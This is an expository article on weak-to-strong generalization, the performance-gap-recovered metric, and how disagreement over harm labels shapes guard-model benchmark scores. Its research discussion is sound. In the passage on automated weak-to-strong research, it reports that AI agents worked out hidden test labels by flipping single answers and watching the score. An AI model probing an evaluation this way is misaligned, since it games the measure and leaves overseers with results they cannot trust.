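# Contested harm labels and what it means for a model to surpass its supervisor

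## How a model is scored against the supervisor that labeled its training data

Harm classification is the task of deciding whether a text is harmful. The text may be an insult in a comment thread, a request for dangerous instructions, or a chatbot's reply to such a request. Online platforms and AI companies leave much of this work to machine learning models, which learn it from examples that a person or another model has labeled. Those labels reflect one way of drawing the line between harmful and harmless, and people draw that line in different places.

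A separate line of research studies models trained on labels from a less capable supervisor. The trained model often scores higher on tests than its supervisor, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. This interests people who work on AI safety because humans may one day have to supervise systems that are better than they are at the task. Comparing the scores requires an answer key, and datasets of harmful text generally don't have one as widely accepted as the solutions to chess puzzles.

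### The weak-to-strong experiment

The standard setup comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which addresses a possible problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method companies use to train chatbots. Human raters compare a model's answers, and training favors the ones they prefer. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but it may stop working once a model writes a million lines of code that no rater can follow. Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human.

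For each task they began with a dataset that already had *gold labels*, the labels that a test set treats as correct. They trained a small model on half of the data, gold labels included. This small model is the *supervisor*. It then labeled the other half, and a larger model, the *student*, learned from the supervisor's labels alone. For comparison they trained a second copy of the larger model on gold labels. That copy is the *ceiling model*, and its score stands for what the larger model can do when its labels come straight from the answer key. Finally they tested supervisor, student and ceiling model on fresh items, again against gold labels. (More generally, a supervisor is any person or model whose labels a student learns from; "weak supervisor" marks the case where it is the less capable of the two.)

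Burns and colleagues measured how much of the distance between supervisor and ceiling the student recovered on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two answers a human rater will prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of that distance when trained on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2, but the share depended on which models were paired. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median was about 25%. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even against the supervisor's label, raised the median to nearly 80%. On reward modeling, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues left open why the results on reward modeling differed from those on the language tasks.

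A student can do better than the labels it learned from. The favored explanation is that a large model has already picked up the task during pretraining, so the supervisor's labels mostly have to indicate which task to perform. The supervisor's mistakes also seem hard for the student to reproduce. Larger students repeated fewer of them than smaller students, although training pushed all of them toward imitation. Some early tests suggested that the kind of error matters too.

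EleutherAI, an open research group, repeated the experiment with public models and found the same effect on 21 datasets. It used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with eight billion. The group offers a Bayesian explanation, in which the training data favor the supervisor's rough heuristics but the student starts with a stronger prior for the real task. It also warned that if researchers kept training fresh copies of the student on the previous copy's labels, the student might settle on whatever classification is most natural for it, even if that is unrelated to the original task.

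### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues condensed the three test scores into one number, *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, gets 0, one that matches the ceiling model gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative value. PGR isn't useful when the supervisor already does almost as well as the ceiling model. For this reason, EleutherAI set aside four datasets, three of them about ethics, on which supervisor, student and ceiling model all performed almost perfectly.

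All three scores use the same gold labels. When the student and supervisor give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the student's advantage comes entirely from the items on which they differ. In a yes-or-no task with 100 test items, a student that scores 70 to its supervisor's 60 might have differed from the supervisor on 20 items, with the gold label matching the student's answer on 15 and the supervisor's on 5. Only the gold labels determine which of those 20 differences count as improvements and which count as new mistakes. The denominator depends on gold labels twice, because the ceiling model is trained on gold labels and its test answers are scored against gold labels too.

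What a gold label records depends on the task. In the chess data, it is the best move in the position. Four of the 22 language datasets come from ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios, where the label may mark whether someone's excuse is valid. In reward modeling, it records which answer a rater preferred. Burns and colleagues call all of these ground truth. They note that no such labels would exist for tasks too hard for humans to evaluate, and that they used them for the sake of the experiment. EleutherAI concluded that somebody still has to verify that a student has generalized in the desired direction, which requires a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

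Later work has relied more heavily on PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, search for weak-to-strong methods that would raise it. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it brought no significant gain.

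Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, says the problem was chosen for its "single, objective measure of success". That measure, PGR, is objective in the sense that anyone with the same gold labels and predictions will compute the same number. But some of those gold labels come from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five raters score the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters diverged over which answer was better in 24% of the dataset's pairs. PGR depends so directly on the gold labels that the agents found they could work out a test item's hidden label by switching their answer to that item alone and checking whether PGR went up.

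### Guard models and harm labels

A *guard model* is a classifier that marks prompts to a language model, or its responses, as safe or unsafe. A company can use one to stop a request before the chatbot answers it, or to withhold an answer from the user. *SafePro* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that do professional work, describes guard models as small, specialized models that are more efficient to run than a large general one. Many judge text against risk categories that their developers fixed in advance, though *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, also covers guards that accept categories from the user.

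Harm classification seems a convenient place to try weak-to-strong training. The labels are binary, which makes accuracy and PGR easy to compute. If a guard model uses finer labels, evaluators can merge them into two, as *UniGuard* (2026) does to compare guards. Machine labelers also cost less than human ones. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a training set of 1.19 million samples, part of which was labeled by a vote among several large Qwen models. On a validation set labeled by people, the votes achieved an F1 above 0.9. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged; 1 is perfect.) There are also many benchmarks, and the same team scored its guards on seven English test sets for prompts and another seven for responses.

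In that project the labelers were much larger than the guards, with up to 235 billion parameters against at most 8 billion, so the supervisor was the stronger model, the reverse of the OpenAI setup. A student can outscore its supervisor in either setup, as measured against the gold labels.

### Agreement, noise and readings

To learn how firm a set of harm labels is, researchers ask several people to label the same texts and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead when one label is much more common than the other, because two raters who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time by coincidence. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out the usual correction, Cohen's *kappa*:

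kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each flag 10 comments out of 100 and agree on 86 of the 100, their kappa is roughly 0.22. Flagging at random at that rate would have produced agreement on about 82 comments, so kappa is (86 − 82)/(100 − 82). If each had flagged 50 comments, chance agreement would be 50, and the same 86 would give a kappa of 0.72. Kappa is 1 for full agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for systematic disagreement. A variant called Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. Researchers often describe ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", but as James points out, the cutoffs are not universally accepted.

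A low kappa does not show why raters disagree. One rater might mark the comment "That referee is a clown" as harmful because a finger slipped. This is *label noise*, a mistake that the rater would correct on reflection. Two careful raters might also label the comment differently because one follows a policy under which any insult aimed at a particular person is harmful, while the other follows a policy that tolerates mild grumbling about officials at a match. Neither would change the label on a second look, because they are applying different *readings*. A reading is a defensible way of drawing the line between harmful and harmless, whether it is written down as a policy or exists only in a rater's judgments. A text that two readings label differently, such as this comment, is a *contested item*.

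Some definitions of noise assume each item has one true label. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures that label, and treats disagreement rooted in the raters' own beliefs as signal. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for errors that does not require a true label. Four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, a task unrelated to harm. They labeled 500 items and wrote an explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it.

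The annotators stood by about 89% of their explanations, and an average of 1.5 labels per item remained after the errors were removed. That average would be lower in ordinary data, because the items came from a pool already known for disagreement. The test is also imperfect, since in one case an annotator rejected their own label even though two of the three colleagues found it sensible. Still, the procedure separates labels that annotators take back from lasting disagreements well enough to show that both occur, sometimes on the same item.

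Settled differences may well account for most of the disagreement in the kind of data that trains chatbots. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of HelpSteer2 and a similar dataset, MultiPref, in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

Developers of guard models have encountered the same distinction. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists annotation noise and "controversial" content, whose label may vary with context or policy, as separate problems. To find the controversial items, the team trained a strict classifier and a lenient one and marked the texts on which the two conflicted. This method is indirect, because a conflict between the classifiers shows only that a text lies near the boundary they learned. Concluding that two defensible policies would label the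 text differently requires further argument.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) does not distinguish between a supervisor's mistakes and its disagreements with the gold labels over policy. Suppose a supervisor follows the strict policy and labels the comment about the referee harmful, while the gold label follows the lenient policy and the student answers "harmless". The student gets the same credit as it would for correcting an accidental mislabel. If the gold labels are themselves in dispute, it is unclear what a student has achieved by outscoring its supervisor.

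## How much human raters disagree about harm, and why

Harm datasets usually record the judgments of three to five people per text, which is too few to tell one rater's mistake from an opinion that a third of the public shares. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents data collected to capture the full range of opinion, with more than 2.5 million ratings from almost 300 raters on 1,340 conversations between people and a chatbot.

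### The DICES ratings

In the conversations, people had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer. Raters read up to five turns and judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 or 24 questions. These covered content that could help someone do serious harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political controversy and breaches of policy. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rater's overall verdict as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any question.

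In the larger part of the dataset, 173 raters in India and the United States each judged some of the 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. In the smaller part, 123 American raters of varied age and ethnicity each judged all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of these raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously quickly or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 raters' verdicts were just over 60% safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

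In-house safety experts also labeled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them. A classifier that reproduced the majority verdict perfectly would therefore agree with the experts only about 66% of the time. Random mistakes by crowd raters can't explain much of this gap, because they rarely change the majority among a hundred people unless opinion is already close to even. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened on only 4%. These experts write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may have applied a stricter policy than the crowd had in mind.

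Aroyo and colleagues also compared agreement within ethnic groups. Latine raters agreed most on a standard measure of reliability, while white raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. Some demographic traits seemed to influence safety judgments more than others. But the researchers acknowledge that they could not separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design or low-quality items. No rater judged the same conversation twice, so an "unsafe" rating from someone who misread the reply looks the same in the data as one from someone who understood it and objected.

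### Agreement in later studies

Trained raters with written rules do not fully agree either. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. Three people judged each tweet, using a codebook that followed Twitter's policy at the time. The researchers hid four known cases in every batch of 2,500 tweets and returned the whole batch to any annotator who failed to spot them. Even so, the annotators' overall agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.50.

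Kappa ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish across eight languages, and from 0.50 in Kenya to 0.64 in the United States across four further samples from English-speaking countries. Language alone can't explain these differences, since the general English sample reached only 0.42. Each sample had a team of three annotators, so a figure may reflect those people as much as their language or country. Kappa also falls when a label is rare, and only about 0.3% of tweets were hateful. For scams, which the annotators also labeled on part of the sample, raw agreement exceeded 97% but kappa averaged 0.25 across languages.

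Other recent studies report agreement in the same range. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked three speakers of each of six languages whether Reddit comments might be toxic, and showed them the surrounding thread. Kappa averaged 0.42 and ranged from 0.32 for German and Dutch to 0.60 for Turkish. The English and Dutch annotators were experts, but they agreed no better than the students who annotated the other languages. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), four annotators reached 0.65 on 158 segments of Punjabi songs.

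Some texts cause far more disagreement than others. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. A language model had written the prompts in graded versions, from benign to plainly harmful, and the researchers picked many from the middle. Ratings varied most in the middle-to-high range. One such prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The pattern is partly arithmetic, since ratings that average close to 0 or 100 have little room to spread.

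*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports an average disagreement score of 0.50 on social media posts that the majority of raters labeled hateful and 0.13 on the other posts. A dataset of mostly harmless posts can therefore show high raw agreement even if raters often disagree about the posts that moderators care about.

Raters' backgrounds explain little of this disagreement. In *PluriHarms*, traits such as education, politics and moral values accounted for about 2% of the variance in ratings, or about 7% once the statistical model allowed traits to interact. Features of the prompt accounted for 27%. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. Still, a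 rater's background poorly predicts how that person will judge a particular prompt, and the unexplained variation includes both personal conviction and noise.

### Inferring the rule a rater follows

Asking raters for their reasons is expensive, and people often misreport how they reached a decision. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried instead to work out each rater's rule from the labels alone.

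Disagreement between raters can have three causes. In an *operational failure*, a rater misunderstands the task or carries it out wrongly. *Policy ambiguity* means the instructions leave room for interpretation, as when a ban on "offensive language" does not mention quotation for educational purposes. *Value pluralism* means raters hold different views of what is harmful. Better training addresses operational failures, and clearer wording addresses ambiguity. Pluralism requires a decision about how to accommodate the different views.

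The method starts by turning each text into a checklist. GPT-4o listed the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and the researchers merged these into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". An embedding model, which measures similarity of meaning, then marked the concepts present in each text, about ten on average. The checklist records that a text mentions a weapon, for example, and leaves open whether the mention is harmful. (For DICES the researchers built a separate list, with entries for what the user and the chatbot were doing.)

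The researchers then fit a simple model for each rater that predicts the rater's labels from the checklist. One version adds up weights for the concepts and predicts "unsafe" when the total is high enough. The other learns rules such as "unsafe if A and B both appear, or if C appears". Both treat a text as safe by default. To compare two raters, the researchers list the concepts or rules that appear in one fitted model and not in the other.

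The researchers first tried this on five language models acting as raters. The fitted models predicted 71% to 83% of the labels correctly across two datasets, but the rule-based version identified only 47% to 78% of the "unsafe" verdicts. In a controlled test, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered the difference. They also edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts behind a verdict. The fitted model and the rater still agreed on most of the edited texts, although some edits did little more than add a disclaimer.

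Oesterling and colleagues then fit a rule for each human rater in DICES and compared it with one fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters marked a reply unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the chatbot had answered safely. This is an operational failure, because they judged the wrong part of the conversation. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute these objections to policy ambiguity, because the instructions did not specify whether such replies are adequate.

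One study looked for value pluralism by fitting rules to the majority verdicts of demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters judged the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters objected to a reply that suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, but raters with a high school education or less did not. For most groups, some rules identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

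All three causes plausibly occur in DICES, but the study does not estimate how common each one is. Its total of 43,050 ratings from 123 people includes those from the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so careless work may be overrepresented. In the published examples of operational failure and ambiguity, the rater is stricter than the expert, but in most mismatches between the crowd's majority and the experts, the majority was more lenient.

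Explaining why raters disagree also takes interpretation. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why, and that ambiguity and pluralism are often hard to tell apart. A rater who objects when a chatbot changes the subject may have read a vague instruction differently from other raters, or may believe that a chatbot should contradict false and hateful claims. Anyone who rewrites the instruction has to decide whether that belief is right.

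### Causes outside the three categories

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) surveys earlier research on toxic comments and gives a longer list of causes. Some lie in the text. A comment may reply to a post that the rater can't see, and raters' guesses about the missing context differ. It may use slang or coded spelling that only some raters recognize, or quote someone else's abuse to criticize it.

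Raters also disagree because they work differently and care about different things. Some raters flag any comment with a swear word and overlook abuse that contains none. A fan may find an insult toxic when it targets their own team and harmless when it targets a rival. A rater may also label the same comment differently on another day, because their views have changed or the comment is borderline.

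Zhang and colleagues distinguish disagreement that would shrink if raters had more information, time or expertise from disagreement that would persist, but they do not estimate how much there is of either. The table gives a rough judgment for the main causes.

| Cause | Would more care remove it? | Would a clearer policy? | Would more raters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or misclick | Yes | No | Mostly, since slips tend to cancel in a majority vote |
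| Judging the wrong part of a conversation | Yes, with training | Clearer instructions would help | Only if most of them understand the task |
| Missing context | No, the rater has to see it | No | No |
| Unfamiliar slang or coded language | Only if the rater looks it up | No | Only if enough of them know it |
| Flagging every swear word | Yes, unless the rater truly objects to the words | Yes, if it covers swearing | Not if the habit is common |
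| Gap in the policy | No | Yes, once someone decides how to fill it | No, they only reveal the split |
| Borderline text on which one rater wavers | Partly | Partly | They steady the average but don't settle the label |
| Different values | No | Raters can apply a policy they disagree with | No, they only reveal the split |

### How much of the disagreement goes away

An experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, partly supports the suspicion that most disagreement comes from bored raters and badly designed tasks. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups, and everyone labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The group that gave its personal opinion had a kappa of 0.20, and the group given a short definition of hate speech did no better, at 0.15. The group given detailed guidelines had a kappa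 of 0.78, and its raw agreement was 94%, compared with 74% for the personal opinion group.

A sufficiently detailed policy thus removed most of the disagreement over those tweets by getting people to apply one belief in place of their own, as it was meant to. Another group with different but equally detailed guidelines might have agreed just as well on different labels. Consistent with this, *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) reports that explicit criteria raised agreement between raters on 400 tweets from the same source. But labels made with the criteria matched labels made without them even less well than the labels made without criteria matched one another. A tweet that gets different labels under two sets of guidelines is still contested, however closely raters follow either set.

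Some gaps in instructions are easier to fill. For instance, the question "Is this harmful?" doesn't specify who might be harmed. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images, has separate questions for harm to the rater and harm to other people.

Schouten and colleagues measured how much disagreement remained after annotators corrected their mistakes. Their English annotators reviewed their answers on 47 comments, this time seeing one another's answers, and corrected their own errors. The questions concerned what a comment implied, such as whether it attributed something negative, neutral or positive to its target. On that question, the annotators had originally given identical answers for 55% of the comments, and corrections raised this to 77%. Mistakes therefore explained nearly half of the disagreement on that question, but less on most of the others.

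Often the annotators decided that their differing answers were all correct. Annotators could summarize one comment about the earthquake in Turkey as either a claim about harm to Turkish Muslims or a criticism of the president. Counting both these cases and the corrected ones as agreement brought agreement to at least 72% on every question. In most of the remaining cases, annotators kept their own answers but accepted the others' interpretations of the comment as valid.

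This exercise supports the skeptic's view that much disagreement is only apparent, but it also shows that careful people still disagree in some cases. The exercise was small, and annotators may have moved toward their colleagues' answers after seeing them. More importantly, it covered only comments that all the annotators had already agreed were toxic. It is unknown how much disagreement about toxicity itself would disappear on a second reading. The closest evidence comes from the language inference study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, in which annotators stood by most of their explanations.

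Discussion between raters seems to help only with the hardest cases. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested this on 50 Wikipedia comments. Raters marked a range on a toxicity scale instead of a single point, which separated each person's uncertainty from the differences between people. Other crowd workers discussed the comments and proposed guidelines, and a new group of raters used five of those guidelines. Disagreement fell by 11.2% on the most disputed tenth of the comments, but did not change significantly across all 50.

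Chen and Zhang also showed raters the post that each comment replied to. This reduced individual raters' uncertainty by 25.7% on the most ambiguous tenth of comments, while disagreement between raters across all the comments stayed about the same or rose slightly. Both results are weak evidence because there were only 50 comments, five of them in the most ambiguous tenth. They suggest that context can help a rater decide what a comment means without making raters agree more on whether it is toxic.

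Adding raters works differently, as a simple model from Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, makes clear. It treats a label as a sum:

label = true value + item difficulty + rater's tendency + momentary slip

With many raters, momentary slips average out. The raters' tendencies average out only to the typical tendency of the pool, so a hundred lenient raters give a precise estimate of a lenient verdict. An item's difficulty affects every rater, so adding raters doesn't remove it. To separate a rater's tendency on a particular item from a slip, researchers would need the same person to label that item more than once, and no rater in DICES did.

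The sum also assumes that each item has one true value. Chew and colleagues offer a second version, in which the true value can differ between people, and a way to assess which version suits a dataset better. They applied both to the language inference data of Weber-Genzel and colleagues, not to harm labels.

Language models can supply extra ratings cheaply, but agreement among models is weak evidence that people would agree. In *StereoTales* (2026), model raters typically agreed with one another more than human raters did about the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotyped associations. But pairs of the five models that Oesterling and colleagues tested gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails texts.

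None of these studies measures what share of harm labels raters would still dispute after correcting their mistakes, seeing the context and understanding the task. Published labels can also hide disagreement. Tonneau and colleagues labeled each tweet by majority vote among three annotators, who discussed any tweet that had no majority. The study's first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked hateful and corrected any labels that didn't fit Twitter's policy. This makes the labels more consistent, but the final label on a disputed tweet depends on one person's reading of that policy.

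## What a gold label records: evidence from comparing safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks usually publish one gold label per item, so anyone who scores a model on a benchmark also adopts its labelers' interpretation of what counts as harmful. This matters because interpretations differ substantially between benchmarks. The clearest evidence comes from a guard model that can switch interpretations without retraining.

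### One guard model under two readings

Qwen3Guard sorts texts into safe, unsafe and "controversial", which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses for content whose label may vary with context or policy. The benchmarks have only two labels, so scoring the model requires counting each controversial text as either safe or unsafe. Strict mode counts them as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe, but the model's output is the same in both modes.

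The Qwen team reports its results as F1, which penalizes both false alarms and missed harm. It can be written as:

F1 = 2 × hits / (items flagged + items with a harmful gold label)

A hit is a flagged item with a harmful gold label. The table gives the scores of the largest Qwen3Guard model, with 8 billion parameters, on seven sets of English prompts. The F1 values are multiplied by 100.

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose | Strict minus loose |
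|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | −12.5 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | −13.9 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | +15.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | +3.6 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | +3.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | +2.1 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | +1.5 |

The strict mode scores much worse than the other mode on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat but much better on Aegis. Guards with only two classes show a similar pattern, because each has a single interpretation of harm built in. For example, WildGuard outscored Google's ShieldGemma-9B by 19 points on Aegis but trailed it by 10 on OpenAI Moderation.

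The same guard outputs can score higher in loose mode on one benchmark and in strict mode on another, depending on how each benchmark labels controversial prompts. Suppose a guard calls 30 of 100 prompts unsafe, 20 controversial and 50 safe, and that 27 of the unsafe prompts and 3 of the safe ones have harmful gold labels. If a lenient benchmark labels only 4 of the controversial prompts harmful, F1 is 0.84 in loose mode and 0.74 in strict mode. If a strict benchmark labels 16 of them harmful, the scores are 0.71 and 0.90.

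The formula and the published scores also put limits on the share of controversial prompts with a harmful gold label. Strict mode flags the controversial prompts in addition to those flagged in loose mode, and the ones with a harmful gold label count as additional hits. Half the strict F1 is therefore a weighted average of half the loose F1 and the share of controversial prompts with a harmful gold label. On OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, strict mode lowered F1, so that share must be below half the strict score, or about 34%. On Aegis, strict mode raised F1, so the share must be above 46%. The true shares may lie further apart than these limits.

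The two modes differ less when the guard judges a chatbot's responses. The gap is 6.3 points on one of the seven response benchmarks and at most 1.6 on the others. The team suspects that designers disagree mainly about when to step in. Some let a borderline prompt through, trusting the chatbot to answer it safely, while others want to stop it before it reaches the chatbot.

### Choosing the reading after seeing the answers

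The 8B model's reported average F1 on prompts is 90.0, ahead of 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best competing guard. According to a note to the results, that average uses whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. With one mode fixed throughout, the model averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, both below PolyGuard. On responses, the model leads in either mode, averaging 83.6 in strict and 82.4 in loose, against 79.9 for the best competitor.

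Switchable modes are useful because a children's app and a tool for security researchers need different settings. But a company would choose the mode based on its own policy, before seeing any results. If evaluators instead choose the mode that agrees better with the gold labels, the model gets some credit for a choice made using those labels.

The team also trained a two-class version of its 4B model. On OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat and Aegis, it scored between the strict and loose modes of the three-class version. On OpenAI Moderation, for example, it scored 70.2, compared with 67.9 in strict mode and 80.2 in loose mode. Much of the shortfall came from where the model set the boundary between safe and unsafe, so the 70.2 alone could mislead a reader into thinking the model was weak at recognizing harm.

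The team also measured the gain from cleaning up the training labels. It split the data in two, trained models on each half to revise the labels of the other, and used the larger Qwen3-32B as a teacher. This raised the 4B model's average F1 on prompts by 0.5 points in strict mode and 1.1 in loose mode, and on responses by 0.5 and 0.8. The team attributes the gains to removing noisy labels. By comparison, the same model's two modes differ by about 7 points on the average prompt benchmark, and by 12 to 15 on the three most affected. A change of reading can therefore move a score far more than a serious attempt at fixing mistakes, though this doesn't show that noise is rare, since the cleanup may have left plenty behind.

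### How the controversial class was built

Few texts in the training data had a "controversial" label to begin with, so the team manufactured the class. It had noticed that the mix of training examples shifts a model's tolerance: doubling the share of safe examples made a model pass some borderline texts that it had previously flagged. It used this effect to produce the strict and lenient classifiers whose conflicts mark a text as controversial. It divided the training data into two halves and trained a pair of models on each, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, and each pair then labeled the half it had not seen. (The team describes the model with extra safe examples as the strict one, which contradicts its own observation about tolerance. One of the two statements is presumably a slip.)

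The paired models learned from the same labels and differed only in how often they saw each class. This step involved no disagreement between raters and no second policy. If the original labelers consistently marked a type of political joke as unsafe, both models would probably flag it with confidence, even if many people would defend it. The models might also disagree about a text in unfamiliar slang when every reader who understood it agreed on whether it was harmful.

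Results in other languages suggest that the middle class includes some plainly harmful texts that the model is unsure about. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, the 8B model's F1 in English falls from 92.1 in strict mode to 74.8 in loose mode. In Arabic, it falls from 88.4 to 43.5. The team's policy does not make harm more debatable in Arabic. The prompts may differ between languages, but a more likely explanation is that the model is less confident outside English and puts more plainly harmful prompts in the middle class.

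The benchmark scores still give the controversial class some meaning, because whatever the class contains, gold labels for its prompts lean one way in ToxicChat and the other way in Aegis. The difference could come from the labelers or from the prompts. ToxicChat's prompts come from real conversations with a chatbot, and the controversial prompts in Aegis might be more harmful.

### Relabeling the same texts

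To separate the effect of how labelers read the texts from the effect of the texts themselves, researchers have to label the same texts again under another policy. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, did this for some items in samples from eight benchmarks. In their system, also called CourtGuard, one language model argues that a chatbot's response is harmful, another defends it and a third gives a verdict. All three use excerpts from two published policies, one by OpenAI and one by the industry consortium MLCommons. When the verdict contradicted the gold label, three people reviewed the case, and the researchers reversed the label only if all three reviewers agreed with CourtGuard.

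The audit reversed 14.67% of the labels in the BeaverTails sample (about 22 of 150) and 14.44% in the ToxicChat sample (about 39 of 270). The paper gives no rates for the other benchmarks, but the total number of reversed labels must be at least 96 of 1,785. One version of CourtGuard had 96 more answers counted as correct after the audit, and each reversed label can change that count by only one.

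The reasons vary by benchmark, largely because the gold labels record different things.

| Benchmark | What the gold label records | Why the common policy can give another label |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Whether an answer neutralizes the risk in the question | Its harm categories are broader and include controversial politics |
| ToxicChat | Whether a conversation is toxic, and separately whether the user tried to trick the chatbot | An empty reply or a refusal is safe, whatever the user wrote |
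| HarmBench | Whether an attack produced a clear instance of the targeted harm | Partial instructions can break the policy even if the attack failed |
| WildGuard | Harm in the prompt, harm in the response, and refusal, as three labels | One verdict can't carry all three, as when a response refuses and then complies |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Whether the response adds risk | Neutrally worded facts may still help someone do harm |

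Suleymanov and colleagues write that a reversal doesn't imply that the original benchmark was wrong, since it often reflects different policy assumptions, a different unit of labeling or a borderline case. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the reversed labels "label noise" and "incorrectly labeled". Both descriptions probably fit some cases. A BeaverTails labeler who marked a comparison of pellet guns and BB guns as unsafe might well retract that label. But nobody asked the original labelers, so the audit can't show which of their labels were mistakes and which followed from their policies.

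The new labels are also open to dispute. In one example where a reader could defend either label, a user asked how to find Los Angeles chop shops, which dismantle stolen cars. The reply suggested contacting the police, the motor vehicle department and local junkyards. HarmBench labeled the reply safe, but the auditors changed the label to unsafe because the reply gave guidance on finding criminals' premises.

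The auditors also reviewed only cases in which CourtGuard disagreed with the gold label, so they could not correct wrong labels that CourtGuard agreed with. One version's accuracy on ToxicChat rose from 72% to 86%, a gain about equal to the share of labels reversed. The audit's design almost guaranteed this result, so it is little evidence of whether CourtGuard is a good judge.

Its effect on other guards is more informative. Before the audit, LlamaGuard 4 beat JailJudge on ToxicChat by 69% to 64%. Afterward, JailJudge led by 79% to 77%. Reversing about one label in seven changed which guard scored higher, although both guards' answers stayed the same. Relabeling could also reverse the ranking of a student and its supervisor.

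In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabeled far more text. Their benchmark, GuardZoo, contains 32,460 items from nine datasets, including ToxicChat, BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0. They judged that converting the old labels directly would introduce errors, so they relabeled every item using one list of 15 harm categories. Three language models from different companies labeled each item. For 20,133 items, all three agreed on whether the item was unsafe and on which categories applied, and the researchers accepted the result. Human annotators decided the other 12,327.

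The models disagreed on 38% of the items, but they disagreed about harm on fewer, because an item also went to the annotators when the models differed only on its category. Mo and colleagues do not report how many of the original labels changed.

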